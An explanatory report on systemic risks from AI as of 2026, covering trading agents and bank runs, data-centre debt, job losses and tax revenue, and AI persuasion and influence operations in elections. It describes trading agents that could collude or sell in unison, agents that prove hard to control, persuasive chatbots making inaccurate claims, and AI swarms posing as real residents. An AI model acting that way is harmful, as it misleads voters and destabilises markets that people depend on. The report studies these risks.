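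### Faster crises

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but could raise only $80 million by selling everything today. The first depositors to ask get all their money and the last get nothing. Customers therefore have a reason to choose an agent that withdraws within a second over one that waits for their approval.

In a 2025 paper, the economists Danielsson and Uthemann analysed this kind of race using game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. As Kohli summarises it, their model shows that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe. The causes are common data, speed, and the greater incentive to sell when others are selling.

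A central bank can save a sound bank by lending it money during a run, but only if the loan arrives before the bank's cash runs out. Drawing on earlier work by Danielsson and Uthemann, Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that central banks may need to check whether they could lend quickly enough to meet much faster demands for cash. Agents could also help stop a run if they could quickly confirm that a bank was sound. Some agents in FRAIL became calmer when they received reliable information about other depositors' commitments.

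In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, began simulating how language models behave in markets, together with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) compares portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others that run on language models. It could test one of Kohli's main assumptions, that formulas are a reasonable substitute for the models. The partners also want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more alike, and whether stress amplifies the effect.

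Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, suggested in the speech *Agents of change* that such work could also examine whether to build public goals into the agents' objectives. The project was still under way in late November.

### What AI agents do in finance today

Breeden said in June that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The claim is based on *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that consulted its own members. The review found that trading firms mainly use AI for small parts of a larger system, such as predicting prices or choosing where to send an order. Controls separate from the AI limit prices and order sizes, and human traders can step in. As far as FMSB knew in February, no firm used generative AI to trade directly.

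*AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, covers more than 800 uses of AI, about half of them already in operation. Only ten involved algorithmic trading, three high-frequency trading and two automated investment advice. AI agents made up 17 percent of all uses, mostly for internal use, and 5 percent of all uses were highly autonomous.

An October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority suggests that agents are gaining freedom across finance. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 percent of all firms surveyed used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Forty-six percent let agents act within set restrictions, 22 percent gave them conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent gave them broad autonomy. These figures are shares of firms, not of money,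 and they cover far more than trading.

Professional traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (2026) expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while. Small investors may adopt AI sooner. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors cited by Kohli, 62 percent used AI tools for investment decisions, although only 22 percent used them for decisions about their portfolios. By July, US lawmakers were questioning the markets regulator about the safety of trading agents after the broker Robinhood introduced AI trading tools, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

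The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in financial markets over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

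The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the use of agents in systemically important parts of finance as still limited. But it says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and when they interact.

Similar AI agents have caused no publicly known market crash or bank run. Selling rules have deepened real crashes, and simulated agents have produced both sell-offs and runs, but a financial crisis started by such agents remains hypothetical.

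### Signs of real danger

A supervisor would first need to know how much money agents manage and how much of it they can move without a person's approval. Surveys that count the firms using agents cannot measure this, because one large broker could let agents manage more money than a hundred small brokers combined.

The next sign would be agents that sell together after prices fall. Kohli proposes an index that combines the size of swings in agents' total trading with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. Across 240 simulated economies, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in later tail liquidation, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. The index has not yet been tested on real trading data. A regulator could still apply the idea by asking brokers for their agents' total daily purchases and sales, without seeing any client's account.

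To blame AI agents for a crash, investigators would need order records showing that agents for unrelated clients sold at about the same time and for the same reason, and that their sales were large enough to account for much of the fall. A sudden crash followed by a quick recovery would not be enough evidence, since that happened in 2010 without AI. A crash caused by AI agents would be systemic if the losses forced investors who had borrowed to sell as well, or left banks unable to lend.

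Bank runs offer a cleaner test, because some customers will use agents while others at the same bank move their money themselves. If a sound bank came under pressure and the agents withdrew much faster than people with similar deposits and the same insurance, that would be strong evidence that agents can start a run or speed one up.

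## Investment debt, jobs and tax revenue

AI could damage an economy even if models made no mistakes and no attacker used them. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and their lenders and shareholders will lose money if customers pay less for AI than expected. If AI instead does everything its developers hope, employers may lay off office workers faster than other employers can hire them. Those workers would spend less, pay less tax and perhaps miss mortgage payments. The investment losses and the layoffs could happen in the same year.

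### From investors to chips and back

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet are among the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. At the start of 2026, these four planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in AI. They had spent nearly $170 billion on AI in the first three quarters of 2024, according to *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, a 2025 paper from the Brussels think tank CFG.

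Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their AI investment out of profits. By June 2026, the largest technology firms were raising about half the money in credit markets, according to *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech by the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) financial counsellor (Adrian, 2026).

The money often passes through several companies. For example, an insurer lends to a company that exists only to own one data centre. That company buys chips from Nvidia and leases the site to a hyperscaler, which rents the computing power to a model provider. The model provider pays with subscription revenue and money from investors, who may include Nvidia or the hyperscaler.

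Meta used a joint venture for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 percent of the venture, so the debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. Under US accounting rules, a company does not record a lease until it starts using the asset, even if it has already committed to twenty years of payments.

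The loop between suppliers and customers also makes it hard to tell how much demand there is for AI. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a model provider, which spends it all on cloud computing, and the cloud company then spends $7 billion of that on the chipmaker's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales and the chipmaker reports $7 billion, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. The chips may still earn back their cost, but these sales are not evidence that they will.

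Three central banks tallied the debts and commitments tied to AI investment in November 2026. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026) reported the US Federal Reserve's (the Fed's) figures. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) added details about banks, and Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) covered the Bank of England's estimates.

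| What the central bank counted | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing, January to October 2026 | Over $680 billion | Fed, in Lichtenberg |
| Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds, all of 2026 | Over $305 billion | Bank of England, in Morningstar |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion | Fed, in Lichtenberg |
| Off-balance-sheet commitments of seven companies | Over $3 trillion | Fed, in Lichtenberg |
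| Off-balance-sheet commitments of eight companies | Over $4 trillion | ECB, in Lichtenberg |
| Largest US banks' exposure to the companies involved | Nearly $1 trillion | Fed, in EconoTimes |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some of the money twice. The two largest are the least like ordinary debt. The Fed's figure includes guarantees that the companies may never have to honour and counts a payment due in fifteen years at full value.

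Companies issued $130 billion of debt for advanced computing in all of 2023, less than a fifth of the total for the first ten months of 2026. According to the Fed, such debt made up about 31 percent of the bonds that financially strong companies outside finance issued in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The Bank of England puts the share at only 8 percent, but it counts only hyperscalers' debt and compares it with the debt of a wider group of borrowers.

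### Are AI shares a bubble?

Adrian told central bankers in June that the boom did not look, so far, like a classic bubble. Earlier in the year, US share valuations had been in about the top 5 percent of their historical range by the IMF's measure. They had since moved closer to the top 20 percent, partly because technology companies earned even more than investors had expected. Investors in 2026 were also still selective, paying high prices for some chipmakers while selling shares in software companies whose products AI might replace. In a bubble, they tend to buy anything connected with the fashionable technology.

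Adrian worried more about whether the profits would last. Competition between the leading model providers, or free models that anyone can run, could push prices down. The debt may also last longer than the equipment it paid for. If a company buys $10 billion of chips with a ten-year loan repaid in equal parts, and the chips are obsolete after five years, it still owes $5 billion and can no longer use the chips to earn it.

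Strong earnings are weaker evidence against a bubble than Adrian's argument suggests. A chipmaker's profits come largely from companies that are spending borrowed money in the hope of future customers, so those profits could stay high until the lending stopped. The ECB wrote in November that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations". This is compatible with Adrian's view, because investors can choose carefully between companies and still be wrong about the whole industry.

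### If AI disappoints its investors

AI revenue could fall short of expectations if customers refuse to pay more for AI or switch to cheaper models. Hyperscalers would then order fewer chips, chipmakers' profits would fall, and shareholders would sell.

Economic growth would slow even if the hyperscalers kept building at the same pace, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $600 billion one year and $900 billion the next, they add $300 billion to demand. If they spend $900 billion again in the third year, they add nothing, and if they cut spending to $600 billion, they subtract $300 billion. The IMF expected world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026, with AI investment offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). In October, 32 countries accounted for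 95 percent of that growth, down from 54 in April (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

A fall in share prices would reduce the value of households' savings and pensions. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices later partly recovered. Economists often assume that people eventually spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. On that assumption, if US households had borne the whole loss and prices had never recovered, they would eventually have cut spending by about $120 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 percent of the US economy.

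Lenders outside the banking system hold the riskiest debt. They include life insurers, funds that buy the bonds of weaker companies, and other private lenders. The banks' exposure is nearly $1 trillion, but much of it is to companies that can easily repay, and the Fed judged the banking system sound. The ECB similarly expects trouble to reach euro area banks mainly through their links with other financial firms.

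Kaufman and Scott described a common shock in which lenders flee every borrower that resembles a failed one, and this seems to fit well here. According to Lichtenberg, Fed governor Michael Barr warned that hidden commitments can make a sell-off worse because investors don't know who holds the risk. The November fall was a modest test. Hedge funds made it worse by cutting their borrowing, but little of the damage reached other markets.

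Governments would quickly lose revenue from capital gains taxes, because investors would have fewer gains. After the dotcom crash, the US government's revenue from these taxes fell from about $127 billion for 2000 to about $49 billion for 2002. Governments may also have less room to borrow than they did then. The Bank of England reported that public debt worldwide was still growing relative to GDP and that several advanced economies were paying close to their highest interest rates in two decades.

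AI borrowing may be partly responsible for those rates, since companies and governments compete for the same savings. The Bank of England thinks this borrowing may be raising interest rates worldwide. Lagarde (2026) told members of the European Parliament on 6 November that hyperscalers' euro bonds had so far had no significant effect on what EU governments pay to borrow, though the ECB expects many more such bonds. Both statements can be true because euro bonds are only a small part of AI borrowing.

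In January 2026 the IMF published a scenario in which AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder. That would reduce world growth in 2026 by 0.4 percentage points, a mild slowdown from the 3.3 percent the IMF then expected to about 2.9 percent. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated the effects of a much larger shock. A fall in share prices on the scale of the dotcom crash would cost US households more than $20 trillion and cut US growth by about two percentage points. Neither estimate implies that the economy would stop working, which would happen only if the losses disabled lenders that other businesses rely on.

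### From a lost job to lost taxes

When an employer replaces a worker with AI, part of the worker's income goes to the AI company, and the rest goes to the employer's customers or owners. The effect on everybody else depends on who gets the money and how much of it they spend.

Suppose AI displaces two million workers in a year, who each earned $100,000 a year. Half of them find new jobs at $70,000, and the other half receive $20,000 a year in benefits. Wages are taxed at 25 percent and benefits are not taxed. The workers lose $130 billion in wages. The government collects $32.5 billion less in tax and pays out $20 billion in benefits, so the workers' net loss is $77.5 billion. If they cut their spending by 80 percent of that, businesses lose $62 billion in sales.

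Their former employers save $200 billion in wages. Suppose they pay $50 billion of it to AI companies. If they pass the remaining $150 billion on to customers as lower prices, the customers spend 80 percent of it on other things. If they keep it as profit, the government takes 20 percent in tax and the owners, who are mostly well off, spend only a fifth of the rest.

| Change over a year | Employers cut prices | Employers keep the profit |
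|---|---|---|
| Purchases by displaced workers | −$62 billion | −$62 billion |
| Purchases out of the savings | +$120 billion | +$24 billion |
| All purchases | +$58 billion | −$38 billion |
| Wage tax and benefits | −$52.5 billion | −$52.5 billion |
| Tax on profits | 0 | +$30 billion |
| Public finances | −$52.5 billion | −$22.5 billion |

The example leaves out AI companies' spending and any further hiring or firing, but it shows that lost demand and lost tax revenue are separate problems, though people often treat them as one. Lower prices protect demand but leave the largest budget shortfall, because the government taxes wages and cannot tax a price cut. When employers keep the profit, the government recovers some of the lost revenue but businesses lose customers.

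Mortgage losses are small at first. If half of the million people still out of work have mortgages averaging $300,000, and one in ten of them defaults, the bad loans total $15 billion. Lenders that recover 80 percent by selling the homes lose $3 billion. In its November report, the Fed found that US household debt was low by historical standards relative to GDP and that most homeowners owned a substantial part of their home's value, so many who lost their jobs could sell instead of defaulting. Selling would no longer protect them if thousands of software engineers in one city put their homes on the market in the same month.

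### Jobs so far

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said in October that AI would affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide and compared it to a slow-moving tsunami. Kurtenbach notes that the figure includes jobs AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates, so it isn't a forecast of unemployment.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI had not affected overall employment, but that demand for early-career workers had weakened in some exposed occupations. The best-known evidence of this weakening comes from US payroll records, which the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analyzed in August 2025. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their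 jobs.

Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, examined US survey data in March 2026 and found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers of any age. However, young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14 percent less often than in 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Together, the two studies suggest that employers are keeping their current staff but hiring fewer beginners. AI may not be the only reason, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had overhired during the pandemic.

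For the economy as a whole, a shortage of entry-level jobs does less immediate damage than mass layoffs, because beginners earn less, pay little income tax and rarely have mortgages. The damage comes later, when firms need experienced staff whom nobody has trained.

Another reason AI has had a small effect on jobs is that employers pay for finished work, and AI has increased activity much more than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

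Most of that gap could arise because AI speeds up only part of the work. If writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the release still takes 77 percent as long as before, so a team can release 30 percent more. The other 64 percent goes on tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. An employer that laid off programmers in proportion to the extra code would soon have too few people for those tasks. This protects jobs only as long as AI remains worse at those tasks, and it is improving at them too.

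### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a firm that sells research to investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It is a fictional memo dated June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction, but software and payments shares fell the next trading day.

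The scenario begins with AI agents that work well. Companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers take worse-paid jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs, while those still employed save more because they expect to be laid off next. As sales fall, companies protect their profits by buying still more AI and dismissing more people. Software companies that have lost customers to AI default on loans from private lenders. Then well-paid homeowners, whom banks had considered their safest borrowers, begin to miss mortgage payments, and tax revenue drops just as the government needs to support the unemployed. Citrini calls what the machines produce "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but provides no income to the people who would have spent it.

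Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days. Flight argued that when AI makes services cheaper, everyone who uses them has more buying power, and that people tend to find new things to buy. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would lead to a fifteen-hour working week, but people mostly chose to consume more. In Flight's view, demand would stay depressed only if AI replaced nearly all labour without being limited by computing power, companies invested little of their profits, and governments did nothing.

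Governments have replaced lost income quickly before. US unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, higher than in Citrini's scenario, yet total household income after tax rose that spring because Congress sent cheques and raised unemployment benefits. Support on that scale is harder to arrange for job losses with no end date. It would also be more expensive now, because interest rates are higher and central banks are raising them to contain energy prices.

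Citrini's argument depends on what happens to the money employers save through layoffs, because layoffs alone don't produce a collapse. In the worked example, two million people are out of work in both cases, but purchases rise by $58 billion if employers cut prices and fall by $38 billion if they keep the profit. The argument requires most of the savings to go to companies and owners who neither spend nor invest them, and this has to continue for years without competitors undercutting prices or a government taxing the profit. That is plausible for a few quarters, because prices adjust slowly and a company that expects a recession may well hold on to its cash. The idea that it would last for years remains a conjecture, and the jobs data do not yet show layoffs on the scale Citrini describes.

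### How fast is too fast

US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, and most of them find work again. The number out of work at any time depends on two speeds:

people out of work = people displaced per year × years each takes to find a job

CFG proposed that the EU test its institutions against a case in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years, instead of the 20 to 25 commonly assumed. If a country had 100 million workers, 40 million of them in knowledge work, and employers actually replaced half of the knowledge workers, 20 million people would lose their jobs.

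| Employers replace 20 million workers over | Displaced per year | Out of work if a search takes six months | Out of work if a search takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 million | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| 4 years | 5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |

The same total number of job losses can raise unemployment by anything from a barely visible amount to a tenth of the workforce, depending on how quickly jobs disappear and how quickly people find new ones. Faster layoffs can also slow the search for work. A laid-off accountant normally looks for another accounting job, but if every firm is cutting accountants, finding work takes as long as learning a different trade.

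Most US states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks. A household may get by on benefits and savings during a shorter job search, but may have to sell its home if the search takes two years. Adjustment therefore starts to fail when typical job searches outlast benefits. A government can track search times directly, and can extend benefits to cover longer searches.

Gradual job losses can also do lasting damage if they are concentrated in one place. Economists estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated about two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, a small number compared with ordinary layoffs over the same period. Many of the towns that lost those jobs had not recovered a decade later, because their other employers had depended on the affected factories and few of the workers moved away.

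Slow adoption is the greater danger for lenders. If organisations take decades to change how they work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, workers will have time to adjust, but a loan for chips that last five years will fall due long before the borrower has enough customers to repay it. Fast adoption would let borrowers repay many of these loans, but it would put more jobs at risk.

### When both happen together

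Lenders and workers could both be hurt if AI becomes very capable and very cheap, an outcome that follows from Adrian's doubts about profits. Employers would replace staff as fast as in Citrini's scenario, while competition would keep model providers from charging enough to repay the money borrowed for their data centres. Railway and telephone companies have gone bankrupt after building networks that turned out to be extremely useful. The Fed compares the data-centre boom with the telecom boom of the 1990s, and according to its November report, the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the earlier boom.

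Governments would then lose capital gains tax and income tax in the same budget. Investors with losses on shares might sell government bonds to raise cash, which would increase borrowing costs for governments that needed to replace lost wages. The Bank of England considers it more likely than before that several such weaknesses will be exposed at the same time. The danger that most worried the FSB in August was a cyberattack on banks. An attack in the same weeks would hit lenders that were already short of capital. Investment agents with similar selling rules could also deepen the fall in shares.

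Investors share some of these fears. When the New York Fed surveyed 23 market contacts in September and October, 87 percent named AI among the main threats to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50 percent in the spring. Their concerns included uncertain returns on investment and a possible fall in AI shares. The survey is evidence of what professionals worry about, and such worries may make lenders more careful.

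Nobody has observed this combination, and each step in it depends on a condition that may not hold. Lichtenberg reported that Fed staff have begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. Cheap, capable AI could produce both at once by benefiting the companies that use it while disappointing those that financed it. A test that treated the two as alternatives would omit the case that strains public budgets most.

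## Public opinion and elections

A government that has to raise taxes or support millions of unemployed people needs voters to accept that it won office fairly. AI poses a systemic risk to that acceptance if it lets one company or government push millions of voters in the same direction unnoticed, or if it leaves voters without enough shared evidence to agree on who won. Changing some people's minds isn't enough to make the risk systemic, because parties, newspapers and neighbours do that too.

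AI could affect elections through four mechanisms, and each needs different conditions to work at scale.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it needs at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in conversation | A chatbot argues with a voter | Many voters willing to talk to it, and an effect that lasts until the vote |
| Fabricated evidence | A fake recording or document discredits a candidate or a count | A large audience that believes it before anyone disproves it |
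| Coordinated false accounts | One operator poses as many separate people | Platforms that fail to remove the accounts, and real users who pay attention to them |
| Errors or slant in chatbots | A voter asks a question and gets a wrong or one-sided answer | Widespread use, and mistakes that favour the same side |

### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, in which the model argued for one side. Compared with a control group, opinions moved by 9.4 points on average. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month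 after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36 to 42 percent of the change.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the participant, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Limiting access to the largest models would not prevent this kind of persuasion. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, moved opinions by about 6 points on its own and about 9 when a second model picked its most persuasive replies.

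More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, checkers rated 62 percent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. Falsehood didn't seem to help, because a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because models run out of accurate claims when they have to produce dozens in a few minutes.

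*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes experiments with chatbots during four real campaigns: the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already knew so much about both candidates. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

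Vargiu and Nai (2025) pointed out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots in these campaigns were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions. Two campaigns that used the same model with the same instructions could therefore spread different amounts of misinformation.

Newer AI models can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. The debaters took 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

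Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. Most of the persuasion also wore off. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign's use of chatbots in the spring would therefore have little remaining effect by November.

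### Getting voters to talk

These experiments overstate the effect on an election because the researchers paid people to take part. A campaign first has to find voters who are willing to argue with a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit them through advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, of whom 73, or 0.9 percent, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The effect on the whole audience is:

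average shift = share who talk × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

If the immediate effect is 10 points and 40 percent of it lasts, the average shift is 0.009 × 10 × 0.4, or about 0.04 points. That is more than 250 times smaller than the laboratory result. Even this estimate may be too high, because people who sign up for paid surveys probably read more carefully than people who tap on an advertisement.

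Chen and colleagues estimated that winning a vote with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on two assumptions, which they acknowledge. The first is that chatbots work as well in real life as in a survey. The second is that advertisements work only 1 percent as well in real life as in a survey, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote. They also used models from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as the advertisements, so a newer chatbot might be more persuasive with each voter it reached.

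A company that runs a popular chatbot does not have this recruitment problem, because its users open the chatbot on their own, often to ask a question, and may return every day.

### Fake evidence and the liar's dividend

To mislead voters, a fake recording has to reach them before someone exposes it. In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden won the primary easily. In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 percent of the vote. Journalists and officials exposed both fakes quickly, but they would have less time to expose one that appeared on the afternoon of a close election.

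Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) from elections in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half the cases. They judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI, for example by giving a real photograph a false caption.

Public awareness that convincing fakes exist can also do harm, because it makes it easier for dishonest people, including politicians, to dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit to the dishonest. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally in Detroit, although thousands of people had attended the rally and several news organisations had filmed it.

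*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling a true scandal misinformation. Participants read about or watched a video of a real politician's scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician denied it this way. The denial won back more support than saying nothing when participants had read about the scandal, but generally did not help when they had watched a video of it. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make convincing video from a sentence of text, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

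Suspicion of AI content is already common, which makes it easier for politicians to deny real recordings. *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports the results of an October poll. The figure is better evidence of this suspicion than of deception, because voters who are still fooled don't know it, and others may have wrongly decided that a real advertisement was fake.

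Doubt about whether evidence is real matters most after a close vote. Officials often answer claims of fraud with video of the counting room or with scanned ballots. If the losing side assumes that AI could have produced this evidence, it no longer settles the dispute, even if every vote was counted correctly.

### Crowds that don't exist

People also judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) warns that swarms of AI agents could exploit this. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text. In a swarm, each agent has its own personality and memory, varies what it writes, and adjusts when real users respond. The agents still pursue a shared goal, with little human supervision.

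Suppose a town's online forum has 200 active members and an operator adds 20 AI accounts posing as residents. For months the accounts discuss potholes and recommend plumbers. A week before the election, several of them mention long queues at one polling station and others agree. No single post is suspicious, but some real residents may decide to stay at home. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) calls the main danger "synthetic consensus", a false impression that everyone agrees.

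The *Science* article is an argument by 22 researchers, not an experiment, so the idea of a swarm changing an election is still conjecture. There is some evidence for one step, getting into a community unnoticed. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The moderators learned of this only when the researchers told them. But that forum was an unusually easy place to persuade people, and the accounts did not pretend to agree with each other.

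A platform is more likely to catch an AI swarm by looking at many accounts together than by judging single posts. Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* lists proposed defences, including looking for statistically unlikely agreement and making fake engagement less profitable. Outside researchers usually lack the data to look for such agreement themselves.

### How far known campaigns have spread

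The campaigns that investigators have caught look less sophisticated than a swarm. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The local people they hired apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and produced much of the centre's published research themselves.

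Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks and to write scripts for fake audio. Some of these falsehoods spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating it has given a campaign it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, in which they had an obvious reason to exaggerate their success. The fact-checks and denials are better evidence of the operation's reach because they came from outside it.

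The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which few people liked, answered or saw. The articles probably reached more readers than the comments because real editors published them.

Two other campaigns pretended to be part of an existing debate or institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August the company banned Russian accounts that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that secretly joined the American argument over data centres. *Cheap Tricks*, by the research firm Graphika, found that some AI-enabled campaigns rely on large amounts of low-quality content and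 get minimal engagement.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview published by LAist that AI helps operators write more and translate better, but does not help them get the result to people in a credible way. Consistent with this, the campaigns of 2026 spread furthest when they borrowed the credibility of real researchers and publications.

However, OpenAI can detect only operators who use its own models. Its reports would not include a swarm that used an open-weight model running on its operator's own computers.

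### Asking a chatbot about an election

Surveys give different estimates of how many Americans used AI to prepare for the November 2026 midterm elections. In an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre, 21 percent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) put the share at 8 percent, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults. The Pew survey did not count people who only planned to use AI, which probably explains part of the gap.

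Elections are a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 0.5 percent of the US conversations were about elections or voting, and in 0.01 percent users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. Even a small share can be many people when a chatbot has millions of users, and Anthropic expected the share to rise as election day approached.

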